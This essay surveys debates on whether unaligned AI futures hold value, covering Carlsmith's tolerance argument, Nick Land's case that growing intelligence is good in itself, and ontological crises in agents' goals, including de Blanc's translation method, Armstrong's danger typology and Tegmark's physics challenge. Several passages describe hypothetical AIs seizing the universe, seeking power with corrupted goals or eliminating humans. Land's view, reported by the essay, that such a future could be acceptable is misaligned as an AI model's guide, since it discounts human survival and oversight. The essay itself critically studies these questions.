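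Paul Christiano has asked when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. In his sense, an aligned system tries to do what its operator wants. An unaligned system could still care about friendship, knowledge or the welfare of others, so the future it creates might be worth a lot to us. Christiano doesn't think we should assume this about whatever AI we happen to build. He considers a more specific case in which people simulate the evolution of a civilisation and hand over control to it. One commenter objected that anyone who trusted such a civilisation would be hoping its values were close to human ones, so in practice it would be aligned.

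*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect futures shaped by unaligned AI to be almost worthless because they picture a paperclip maximiser or assume the AI would have roughly random preferences. The paper relies partly on a Twitter poll, which may explain why some people hold this view but isn't evidence of what real systems will value. It is reasonable to ask for separate evidence that a system trained on human writing would share no values with people.

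### Differences between people

If small differences in values are disastrous, other people's values should worry us too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetitions of the best experience, or with happy lives inside a simulation. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of a future that has lost nearly all its value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure as possible, could also split into factions that define perfect pleasure slightly differently, and each faction might regard the others' ideal universe as a waste.

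Carlsmith follows this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If you trust only people with exactly your values, you can trust only yourself. Even reading a book or having indigestion might change your values a little, so by this reasoning you should take over the universe as soon as possible. He doesn't hold this view, and thinks that a great many people with that much power would create something far better than paperclips. People might also come to agree after reflection, which would be a reason for optimism, but he regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence.

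A commenter on Carlsmith's essay draws a stronger conclusion from population growth, which fills the world with people who don't share your exact values and reduces your share of power. You probably still wouldn't be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. The commenter thinks something is wrong with any argument for the danger of AI that implies you would be.

Defenders of value fragility can answer that nobody in ordinary life has the power to rearrange galaxies, and that most people have limited wants, have to trade with each other, and care at least a little about what happens to others. The comparison shows that people with different values can live well together under these four conditions. It doesn't show what would happen if one person or machine no longer needed anyone else.

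Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem is partly about the balance of power. Several powerful machines might be better than one, but if one wants staples, another thumbtacks and another paperclips, they could divide the universe among themselves and leave nothing for humans. Humans benefit from a balance of power only if they are strong enough to bargain or at least one of the stronger parties cares about them.

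### Tolerance as a value

In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that human values cover how to treat those who disagree with us, as well as how to use matter and energy. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser.) Being nice, in his sense, means giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. You don't have to adopt those preferences, and he makes exceptions for evil ones. But he thinks you shouldn't kill or enslave people for having them, and you should help when you can do so with little sacrifice.

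A liberal society could include people who love paperclips above all else. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, they obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and use their own money to fill their garages with paperclips. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do with stamp collectors. Their goal is as pointless as Clippy's, but unlike Clippy they respect boundaries, meaning other people's bodies, property and freedom to live as they choose.

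People often treat two fears about AI as one. The first is that machines will kill everyone and take what belongs to us, and the second is that they will use the distant galaxies for something we consider worthless. A machine that respected boundaries wouldn't kill us or take what is ours, however much it valued paperclips, but one without that respect might, even if its values about happiness were nearly perfect. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to turn human bodies into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

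Tolerance is an unusual value for a machine to share with us, because it doesn't require the machine to know exactly what we value. A machine that lets you use your own house as you like can be wrong about art, friendship and boredom without ruining any of them for you. Tolerance also limits optimisation, since a tolerant machine won't treat everything in reach as raw material. But Carlsmith doesn't claim that AI systems will be tolerant. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems won't have it by default in any form we would like.

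If an AI with different values tolerated humans, the amount of value this saved would depend on which standard of worth we use. Suppose a machine leaves humans the solar system, safe and free, and turns every other star into paperclips. If a flourishing civilisation around one star is enough to satisfy our values, we have lost very little. On a linear view, where twice as many flourishing civilisations are worth twice as much, we have lost nearly everything, although nobody has died and our descendants may be very happy.

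## Whether a universe of growing intelligence is good whatever else it holds

Suppose the machine fills the distant stars with ever more capable minds instead of paperclips, and that these minds have no interest in humans and share none of our tastes. By ordinary human values, this might be nearly as great a loss as the paperclips, but lumpenspace would call it a success. In the LessWrong thread, lumpenspace called a paperclip universe "dead residue" and described the growth of intelligence, complexity, agency and understanding as "the only process we know that can generate new value."

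Lumpenspace doesn't promise that such a universe would be good for us. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* allows that a superintelligence might not care whether humans survive, and that value is very fragile if "value" means the exact continuation of present-day human morality. But lumpenspace doubts that only human brains can steer the universe towards understanding, beauty and new standards for judging things. On this view, a universe where humans are no longer what matters most could still contain much of value.

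### Nick Land's case for intelligence

Much of this view comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who set it out in short essays on his blog *Xenosystems*. Land is also a prominent writer in neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy and egalitarianism, but you can judge his case for intelligence separately from his politics. Jessica Taylor reviewed a book of the posts in 2024 and considers the essays on thinking its most valuable part.

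In "Intelligence and the Good", Land writes that if you notice your own stupidity, you could learn to accept it or look for a way out. He thinks that even a dim and confused effort to become more intelligent is good in itself, and that if it weren't, we might as well give up. Taylor is inclined to agree.

In "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is impossible. He says an advanced mind acts on itself when it thinks, so it will examine its goals as well as its methods. He holds that anything that produces thinking also produces a will to think, and that no outside purpose can control that will for long. As evidence, he says that evolution failed to make humans care only about spreading their genes, and that Moses had little more success with his commandments. Taylor doesn't think this is a strong argument that a paperclip maximiser is impossible in theory.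 The commenter who gave the diamond example suspected a hidden assumption that a mind which wants intelligence for its own sake can't want anything else for its own sake.

Taylor regards "Will-to-Think" as probably Land's best essay on the subject. It starts from a familiar thought experiment in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would give him murderous desires. He refuses because he opposes violence and can see that he would act on them. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, since foreseeing them would take the intelligence that the pill provides. Land says we trust nothing above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and that anyone who disagrees is in an awkward position because they have to rely on thinking to defend their answer.

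Land is right that you can't reason your way to a general distrust of reasoning. But you can trust thinking as a guide without making it your highest goal. A ship's captain may trust the navigator more than anyone else on board and still not want to go wherever the navigator likes.

Land's defenders can reply that we don't know our destination either. Taylor asks how a rabbit would like someone to arrange computing machinery around the stars. The rabbit has no preference because it can't represent the question, and our present values may give just as little guidance about much of the future. Someone would have to think through what those values imply.

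This is a good reason to keep thinking about our values, but it depends on the values we already have. Gandhi has a reason to take the pill if it helps him understand what his concern for other people requires, but not if it replaces that concern with something else. Nobody should give the pill to Street's version of Caligula, who only wants to make others suffer.

### Whether value comes from intelligence

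In the 2026 thread, Taylor and the diamond commenter worked out a short version of the argument. The commenter's first attempt assumed that nobody can bind an agent to a goal and also let it become more intelligent. Taylor replaced this with a weaker claim:

1. For a wide variety of goals, binding an agent to the goal would prevent it from getting smarter.
2. Goodness comes from getting smarter.
3. So for a wide variety of goals, binding an agent to the goal is bad.

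Taylor made an exception for the goal of becoming more intelligent, and perhaps for other goals that are highly compatible with it.

The best support for the second premise is that minds keep finding new things to care about. Nobody could have loved chess or category theory before someone invented them. In an earlier discussion of Land's essays, lumpenspace asked the same commenter whether australopithecines, our distant ancestors, shared any stable values with modern people. Australopithecines couldn't have understood even representative democracy. If someone had fixed the future to suit them, we would have lost many things they had no way of wanting. Paperclips don't want, judge or invent anything, so in a universe that contained nothing else, nobody would find new things to care about.

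The commenter replied that people need leisure before you can see much of what they value. Early humans may have had values they rarely had time to act on. If so, the changes since then partly reflect greater freedom to act on those values, and intelligence didn't have to create every value people show today.

The claim that goodness "comes from" getting smarter is also ambiguous. It could mean that intelligence is good because of what it produces, or that it is good in itself. Intelligence has produced both vaccines and nerve gas, so on the first reading we need another standard to judge its products, and a universe of growing intelligence is good only if it produces the right things. Calling such a universe good whatever else it holds requires the second reading, which doesn't depend on intelligence having produced other good things. Lumpenspace's defence, however, relies on the good things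 it has produced.

Intelligence may not even fully explain where our values came from. Two equally intelligent species might agree about physics and disagree about nearly everything else if one descended from animals that raised their young together and the other from solitary hunters that ate their rivals' young. Taylor describes a similar view, in which intelligence was one ingredient of human values, the others were basically random, and we happened to get the good ones. Getting the good ones was luck if there are moral facts independent of us, but it is a tautology if "good values" simply means values close to ours. The commenter objected to "random", saying that the accidents that shaped us are a meaningful part of our history.

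Land could answer that evolution is itself a kind of intelligence. According to Taylor, he defines intelligence very broadly in "What is Intelligence?", as something that guides a system into improbable states and corrects its behaviour according to the results. If the definition includes evolution, almost everything we value does come from intelligence, but so do things we don't value, such as tapeworms.

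The philosopher Reza Negarestani connects intelligence with goodness differently. According to Urbanomic's *Reengineering Philosophy*, he thinks intelligence can't be separated from its tendency to upgrade itself, and he interprets that tendency through Plato's concept of the Good. Negarestani's first book showed Land's influence, but Le (2019) explains in *Spirit in the Crypt* that he later abandoned Land's nihilism for a philosophy of mind that draws on Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and Hegel. Sellars and Brandom see thinking as a practice of giving reasons and asking others for theirs.

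If "intelligence" means taking part in that practice, it is easier to believe that more of it is better, because an intelligent being must answer to others. But intelligence in Bostrom's sense is only skill at reaching one's ends, and a machine could be enormously skilled at that without ever offering anyone a reason. So an argument that intelligence in the richer sense is good gives us no grounds to welcome a machine that is intelligent only in Bostrom's sense.

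### Goals that leave room for intelligence

Taylor illustrates the first premise with a paperclip maximiser that has to choose between more intelligence and more paperclips. If the machine really can't depart from its goal, it will choose paperclips. But she points out that it may not face this choice for a very long time. It could keep improving its intelligence until near the end of the universe, and only then start making paperclips in earnest. The agents in the toy universe likewise expanded first and made their chosen material last.

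A paperclip universe might therefore contain billions of years of science and engineering before it became residue. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be surprisingly rich. By lumpenspace's standard, much of that history should count as valuable, even though everyone involved was working towards paperclips. Under known physics, a universe devoted to intelligence would also eventually run out of usable energy and leave residue. Lumpenspace could object that the paperclip universe's last stage is still worthless, but if we judge the universe of intelligence by its history and not by its final state, we should judge the paperclip universe the same way.

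In her review, Taylor expects a paperclip maximiser and an AI with humane goals to agree about what to do for perhaps a million years, including turning most of the Earth into computing machinery. She thinks they would disagree only about "luxury consumerism" in the distant future. That disagreement is bigger than the phrase makes it sound, because it concerns what nearly all the matter within reach is ultimately for. It is also far from obvious that an AI with humane goals would dismantle the Earth, since people live there and many would object.

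Other goals may never conflict with growing intelligence. The commenter gives the example of two people who want to be friends for ever. They would both have to keep growing in ways that kept their friendship fun, because fun depends on change. The commenter thinks many goals are really versions of "get smarter". They define aligning a mind with a goal as making a mind that can grow without limit and still always pursue that goal. By this definition, a machine that had to stay stupid to keep its goal would not be aligned.

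A goal can also restrict intelligence only slightly. Suppose a machine wants to become as intelligent as possible without torturing anyone. This rules out some experiments, so the machine may learn a little less. If intelligence is the only good, that loss makes the universe worse. But most of us would accept a much greater loss of intelligence to prevent torture, which means we think something besides intelligence matters. Taylor's exception for highly compatible goals might cover this machine. If it does, the argument doesn't count against giving an AI humane values that leave its intelligence plenty of room to grow.

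### The many ways to be more intelligent

When the commenter first said that "more intelligence" was as open-ended as "more diamonds", they meant that someone still has to choose what kind. Suppose there are 100 fields of mathematics, and a machine has enough energy to master 50 of them. It can choose those 50 in about 10^29 ways. If there were only 100 fields, machines with enough energy would all master every field, and the differences between them would disappear. But mathematics never runs out of fields, so any machine with limited energy must leave some of it unexplored.

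Mathematicians can even develop their subject in incompatible directions. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. One machine could accept it and explore what follows, another could reject it, and neither would be making a logical error.

The minds could vary still more. The same matter might support one enormous mind, or a trillion smaller ones that argue, joke and fall out with each other. The enormous mind might have the deepest model of the world, but the trillion would contain more agents. Lumpenspace includes both agency and the depth of world models among the things that should grow, but doesn't say how to trade one against the other.

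A defender of Land can accept all this. A standard for good universes can allow more than one, just as a standard for good novels doesn't tell you which novel to write. Taylor recommended "Intelligence and the Good" to the commenter partly for what it says about openness. Land contrasts intelligence with traps, in which a system keeps correcting itself back to its previous state. An open-ended process may be valuable because nobody can predict where it will lead.

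That is a fair answer to the complaint that the goal is vague. But if intelligence alone determines how good a universe is, two universes with equal amounts of it must be equally good, even if the minds in one help each other and the minds in the other use the same abilities to torment each other. Anyone who thinks the first universe is better must value something besides intelligence.

### Intelligence and experience

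The minds might also have no experiences. *Is it the end of all value?* describes the fear that robotic successors will conquer the universe and spread non-conscious matter through the stars. Such machines might prove theorems, design better machines and accurately model the whole galaxy without experiencing anything. They would seem to fit lumpenspace's description of growing intelligence, agency and understanding. Someone who thinks that nothing can be good unless it affects somebody's experience would see no more value in them than in the paperclips.

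Lumpenspace's defenders could say that this situation is impossible, because any system with a rich enough model of the world and itself would be conscious. If so, they still have to consider what its experiences would be like. Pain helps animals learn, and something like it might help machines too. In a comment on *Paperclips can't fight back*, one reader preferred an empty universe to one full of minds that made paperclips and were constantly anxious about their jobs. The anxiety would be just as unpleasant if those minds did research instead. The same reader would much rather have a universe of minds, some of them human, that do what they want and usually have fun.

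### Whether "good" means more than "what we would want"

Taylor and the commenter agreed that it would be good for humans to become much more intelligent, but for different reasons. The commenter thinks it is good because it happens "in the context of human souls", so a machine's growing intelligence needn't be good. Taylor thinks "intelligence is good" comes closer to what she feels than "human intelligence is good". She says she values humans above other animals largely because they think better, and that she might value dogs as much as people if dogs were as smart.

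The dog example supports the idea that species doesn't matter in itself. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence is what matters, because a dog as smart as a person would presumably still be affectionate, playful and easily hurt. A highly intelligent mind with none of those qualities would be a better test.

The commenter tried something like this by asking whether Taylor could imagine a being that she would value less as it became smarter, even if it kept getting smarter without limit. Taylor said she wouldn't want an AI that tortured people to get smarter. She might feel the same about one that killed aliens to stop their progress, though she would want to know how realistic these cases were. She said her claim was that intelligence is good, other things being equal. Few people would dispute that, and it is much weaker than the claim that a universe of growing intelligence is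 good whatever else it holds.

They also disagreed about what "good" means. Taylor holds that "this is good" and "I want this" are different claims. She doesn't think a value is good merely because it seems good to her, just as an answer to a sum isn't correct merely because it seems correct. She was unsure what Yudkowsky means by "good". He might mean what he himself would want on reflection, or what humanity would want.

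The commenter didn't think the argument needed an exact definition. They argued that some human values can survive reflection even though other minds don't share them. People examine these values using other values, revise some and keep the rest, and the commenter saw nothing wrong with that. Yudkowsky defends a similar circularity, in which we have to use our present ways of reasoning even to examine them. He would expect the result to persuade human minds, but not every possible mind.

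Both positions have a weakness. Taylor's comparison with arithmetic assumes that questions about value have correct answers. We can check a sum by counting, but there is no agreed way to check whether intelligence is good. The commenter relies on what humans would arrive at through a "healthy" process of long-term reflection, but people would probably disagree about which processes are healthy, and they would have to use their values to decide.

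### Values that other minds do not share

Taylor gives some weight to whether a value is universalisable, meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on who holds it. Land goes further and looks for values on which many kinds of minds converge. The commenter was willing to use universality as one test among several, but asked how it could lead anyone to stop wanting everything that failed it. Taylor answered that she hadn't gone that far, and that she considers what is good, what she wants and what is universalisable to be three separate things.

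A value can be universal in one way and parochial in another. A father loves his own daughter more than other people's children, and nobody else shares that preference. But he can consistently approve of all parents loving their own children more. If a value is suspect only when its holder can't approve of others acting on the same principle, many parochial attachments are not suspect. They would be suspect only if all minds had to want the same outcome.

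Convergence also isn't always evidence of goodness. If mathematicians in countries with no contact prove the same theorem, the best explanation is that the theorem is true. But the usefulness of energy best explains why agents with very different goals would all try to acquire it. Land thinks the drives that Bostrom calls instrumental are the only real purposes, and that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Even if he is right about the history, it doesn't follow that the original purpose is better than the exaggerated one. Friendship may have begun as a way to survive, but most people wouldn't give up their friends for a slightly better chance of survival.

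Land also can't settle the question by asking who would win. Another participant in the thread argued that thinking uses energy, so the eventual winners might be "locusts", self-copying probes with barely enough intelligence to spread and eat. However likely that is, someone who admires intelligence because it wins would have to welcome the locusts if they won. Thinking that intelligence is good means regretting that outcome, so it is incompatible with treating success in competition as the measure of value.

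The commenter accused the other side of circular reasoning. If you favour convergent values because intelligent minds converge on them, and favour intelligent minds because intelligence is good, you have assumed your conclusion. Taylor replied that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that the commenter couldn't give an ultimate reason for everything they wanted either. That seems right, but then "intelligence is good" has no better foundation than "friendship is good", and a person who cares about both has no reason to give up friendship first.

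The commenter expected people to go on caring about two things however long they reflected. One is that nobody should torture or kill sentient beings, except perhaps in rare cases that meet a very high standard of free choice. The other is that there should be many freely growing minds that reach out to each other in love, play and conversation. The commenter thinks intelligence alone would not produce either concern, because both probably depend on how our ancestors evolved, perhaps especially on their life in groups.

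Taylor was less sure. She guessed that humans, after reflection, would be somewhat less likely than not to rule out killing sentient beings, and more likely than not to want the freely growing minds, though she found that idea vague. She doubted that anyone could predict what people would conclude after vastly more thinking than we can do. The commenter partly agreed. If both are that uncertain, the commenter can't be confident that reflection would preserve these values, any more than Taylor can be confident that it would replace them with a preference for intelligence.

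The commenter was still fairly sure that runaway growth of machine intelligence, if it started now, would be worse than a world without such machines in which humans made themselves more intelligent. They expected the runaway growth to end in something they strongly didn't want. Lumpenspace replied that the alternative wasn't available, citing falling birth rates and public attitudes towards selecting embryos' genes.

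## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent may lose track of what its goal means even if it has every reason to keep that goal. A goal refers to things in the agent's world model, such as coins, people or atoms, and the agent will want to improve that model. If the improved model doesn't contain those things, the agent has to decide what its old goal means now.

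Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the motion of the atoms in the region. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined. The new model may not include them at all. The utility function now has no input, and the agent can't compare plans until it has translated the goal.

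Programmers could avoid the problem by never letting the agent change its ontology, but de Blanc points out that such an agent wouldn't be very powerful. They could also define the goal over the agent's own perceptions. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026), for instance, revises its beliefs about causes, but its utility remains a variable it can observe. De Blanc finds perception-based goals unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about the world, not the agent's perceptions of it.

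### Three ways for an old concept to fit a new model

Sometimes an old concept has one obvious counterpart in the new model. Temperature does under ordinary conditions. Quantum physics defines it differently, but for the air in a room the new definition gives almost exactly the same number as the old calculation. De Blanc's agent could switch to quantum physics and go on heating the room as before.

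In other cases the concept has several possible counterparts, which are equivalent for familiar things but not for unfamiliar ones. Atoms keep some energy of motion even at absolute zero, so near that point "hold the temperature here" and "hold the average energy of motion here" become different instructions. The classical agent never had to choose between them. A diamond maximiser could face a similar choice with lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon found in some meteorites. Each of its atoms bonds to four others, as in diamond, but the atoms form a hexagonal pattern. Somebody who wanted diamonds before anyone knew about atoms had no view about whether lonsdaleite counts as diamond.

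Stuart Armstrong, who has written about what happens when such translations fail, gives an example from relativity. An agent that believes in Newton's physics wants as much pleasure over time as possible. It then learns that moving clocks run slow, so a person travelling at 87% of the speed of light ages about one year for every two that pass on Earth. The agent's goal could now mean two things that it had no reason to distinguish under Newton's physics. If it measures the duration of pleasure by Earth's clocks, a happy traveller with 40 years left will provide about 80 years of pleasure, so the agent should keep everyone moving. If it wants people to experience as much pleasure as possible before some date on Earth, it should forbid them to move.

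The third possibility is that the concept has no counterpart. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a machine that has to find your sister when you don't have one. Pärnpuu calls this a warrantless goal, and argues that people have treated several problems of very different difficulty as one. A LessWrong commenter similarly thought that things that turn out not to be real are much harder to deal with than things that turn out not to be fundamental. A table, for example, is not fundamental, but you can still want one and a carpenter can make it.

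The usual examples may make the problem look easier than it is. According to *Ontological Crises* (2018), writers tend to choose cases where it is fairly clear how people would want to resolve them.

### What could follow from a bad translation

Armstrong also wrote an informal typology of these crises, ranking the possible results by how dangerous they would be to people. The AI Alignment Forum lists it among the notable posts on the subject.

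| State of the AI after the crisis | Danger | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can't make sense of the world | None | It can't do anything effectively, though this is very unlikely, since its own discoveries probably caused the crisis |
| Its goal is scrambled and nothing it does affects the score | Low | It will probably do nothing |
| Its goal is scrambled but it can still affect the score | Very high | It will still seek power, though people may notice how odd its goal is |
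| It has its old goal plus a lot of noise | Highest | People will find the change hard to notice |
| It has its old goal plus a little noise | High | Some safety precautions in the goal may still work |

Armstrong ranks a partly preserved goal as more dangerous than a scrambled one because he assumes that human values are so complicated that even moderate noise would ruin them, and that an AI with nearly the right goal would look trustworthy for longer. The ranking therefore makes most sense for a machine that began with a good goal. If a paperclip maximiser's idea of a paperclip changed slightly, people would be in about as much danger as before.

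The second row is also too optimistic. One commenter imagined an AI that cares only about moving a speck of dust in a distant galaxy, and only if the planet it lies on meets some very unlikely condition. The AI would almost certainly never raise its score, but it would still take over the universe in case such a planet exists. Armstrong replied that he meant an AI for which influencing the score was impossible, not just very difficult. It is unclear whether a machine would ever be completely certain of that.

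### Crises in people

People also revise their ideas of what exists, so their experience might show how to keep a goal through such a change. LessWrong's entry on "ontological crisis" gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. A believer's aims may depend on a particular view of life, and some of them may no longer make sense to her if she gives up that view.

Pärnpuu gives a similar example. A devout Christian helps the poor, goes to church every Sunday and chooses an occupation the Bible approves of. After she stops believing, she may still want to help the poor, but for the common good or out of ordinary decency. The people she helps are still in her world model, so she only has to replace her reason for helping them. She can't do the same with the goal of pleasing God, because God is no longer in her world model.

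In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai doubts that losing faith is much of a crisis, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" isn't very different from the same world without the gods. A commenter replied that it would make a great difference to someone who put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, because concerns that had been too minor to affect her choices would suddenly decide them. Few believers seem to rank their concerns so strictly, since most sometimes break commandments they accept.

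Dai thinks a real crisis would be more like that of a robot built to collect spare change around the house. Its world model contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its utility function scores arrangements of them. A prankster replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function only accepts a list of objects with shapes and colours, which the new model doesn't provide.

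People have learned particle physics and can still pursue their goals. According to Dai, this is because we still think in terms of ourselves, other people and objects, and consult physics only for particular purposes. In our everyday model, pain is something like a label attached to a person, and we can be selfish just by treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others. An AI that modelled the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

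One reader told Dai that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Another asked for a serious practical problem that our ordinary concepts can't handle, and was given the questions of when a fetus or baby begins to feel pain that matters morally and whether animals feel such pain. The everyday model doesn't clearly account for a being that is only partly a person. Dai expects such cases to multiply if people can copy their minds many times, run them on strange hardware or merge with others. For instance, a rule that everyone's views should count equally doesn't settle whether a thousand copies of one voter get one vote or a thousand.

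Another commenter argued that our goals already concern the real world, whatever it consists of. One process turns the world into your picture of it, and another turns that picture into a judgement of value, so together they take you from the world to the judgement. This is a good answer to the claim that a change in physics would leave our values with nothing to be about. But the first process can make mistakes. If you take a waxwork for a person, the combined process counts it as a person too. You need a further standard to decide which results are errors.

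Dai considers the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Many people dislike arbitrary moral choices, but our world models evolved piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to convert them. A reader replied that there are more likely to be too many translations than too few. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change in its old surroundings, a great many new goals will meet it.

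### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes a way to choose among these translations for simple, finite-state world models. Each model has a fixed number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. Chance can affect both the move and the observation.

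You can describe such a model with tables of probabilities, or matrices. For each action x, a transition matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. An observation matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has matrices T₀^x and A₀, and the new one has T₁^x and A₁.

The agent's utility function U scores only the states of the old model. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can translate a new state into a mixture of old ones, such as a half chance of one and a half chance of another. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states in its mixture:

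(U∘φ)(s) = Σ U(o) · φ(o, s),

where the sum covers every old state o, and φ(o, s) is the probability that φ assigns to o when the new state is s.

The agent still has to choose φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend on how the models work, not on the names of their states. If the two models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to an exact match. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

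He also introduces a second map from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can be used to approximate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, you translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the old transitions, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should be close to the new model's own. The old model's observations for a translated state, A₀φ, should also be close to the new model's observations, A₁.

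De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero if the two are identical, and grows as q gives less probability to things that are likely under p. If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a probability of one half, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

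Σₓ [D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version here follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

### The corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past either end, it stays where it is. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

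Most people would say that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one cell short, in the fourth cell from the left, because the right end used to be fourth from the left. He searched for φ with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until it finds no more. The table below gives the best result of ten runs and the resulting utilities for two goals. The second goal, standing in the third cell from the left, is not in de Blanc's paper.

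| Cell in the new corridor | Old cell it translates into | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc reports that the goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. The agent can see when it has reached that end, so any map that matched the right end with a different cell would get the observations wrong.

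If the goal is instead to stand in the third cell from the left, the fourth cell of the new corridor gets the full score of 1 and the third gets only about half. The old third cell was also second from the right, and with five cells the fourth is now in that position. De Blanc's rule has the agent match cells by how they behave, not by their names, and the new fourth cell, like the old third, is one step from the right end. The new third cell is two steps from each end. No old cell was like that, so φ splits it almost evenly between the old second and third cells, which came closest.

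The translation can even give the agent a preference it didn't have before. The agent can stand still only at an end of the corridor, so if its goal is the third cell, the best it can do in the old corridor is to keep stepping off the goal and back. Going left and going right are equally good, since either way it spends half its time on the goal. In the new corridor, stepping back and forth between the fourth cell and the middle one earns an average of about 0.75 per step, compared with 0.5 for the fourth cell and the right end, so the agent will now always turn left. The original goal didn't include this preference, though it may be a reasonable response to an unclear instruction.

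De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds better for the old four-cell corridor, where each cell comes back as itself at least 85% of the time, than for the new five-cell one. The new corridor's middle cell comes back as itself only about 28% of the time, and as each of its neighbours about 36% of the time. A four-cell model can't represent everything in a five-cell one, so a goal that the agent could express only in the new model would be lost if it were translated into the old one and back.

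De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, applies only to one class of models, and would take too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, the program found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve although a better map existed. An agent that stopped at one of these might pursue a worse translation of its goal without knowing it. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the models use time steps of different lengths, or if the world changes continuously.

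Early readers raised other doubts in the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that choosing an ontology involved too many hard philosophical problems for anyone to start looking for algorithms. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical. Measuring probability distribution p against q usually gives a different number from measuring q against p.

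Another problem is that the agent chooses φ without considering U. The method preserves whatever helps to predict transitions and observations, but a goal may depend on something that hardly affects either. Suppose two kinds of machine behave identically but only one is conscious. A map that didn't distinguish them would still predict well, but it would be disastrous for an agent whose goal was to protect conscious beings.

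### Tegmark's physics challenge

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark suspects that some goals may have no acceptable translation into the terms of a better physics. He starts from Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent will try to preserve its final goal. The agent will also try to improve its world model, and Tegmark argues that these aims can conflict. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages compassion and church attendance until it gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls don't exist. Tegmark thinks that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way.

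Tegmark then asks which goals would stay well defined as an agent's picture of the world changes. He says that, leaving quantum effects aside, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, but physics may not have a clear end of time. Words such as "happy" and "meaningful" come from our evolutionary history, and nobody can guarantee that they have a rigorous definition. Most possible arrangements of particles contain no stars, planets or people, so we have no experience to help us judge them. He concludes that, of the goals we could now program, only those stated purely in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined.

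None of the candidate goals Tegmark lists is attractive. A universe with maximum entropy would be uniform and unchanging. An AI could maximise the share of matter that takes the form of humans, or equally of *E. coli*. It could maximise the amount of consciousness, but then it might prefer ten billion people in unbearable pain to nine billion happy ones. Tegmark adds that humans aren't the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with such a goal could probably achieve it better by getting rid of us.

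His argument shows that a goal can fail in this way, but is less convincing about which goals will. Physical quantities are less safe than he suggests. An arrangement of particles is undefined in a physics without particles, which is what happened to de Blanc's agent, and general relativity has no generally accepted definition of the total energy of the universe. Nor does a goal need to score every possible arrangement of matter. "Make paperclips" is vague about objects the size of a molecule, but an agent can still tell a warehouse full of paperclips from an empty one.

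The souls example also depends on how the AI changes its mind. If it only comes to think that souls are very unlikely, its goal stays well defined. Suppose it gives souls a one-in-a-million chance of existing, and one plan would save a thousand souls if they existed while another would save none. The first plan has an expected score of 0.001 and the second has 0, so the AI chooses the first. It will keep trying to save souls, because if souls don't exist, its choices don't affect the score. Tegmark's problem arises only if the AI adopts a model in which it can no longer describe a soul.

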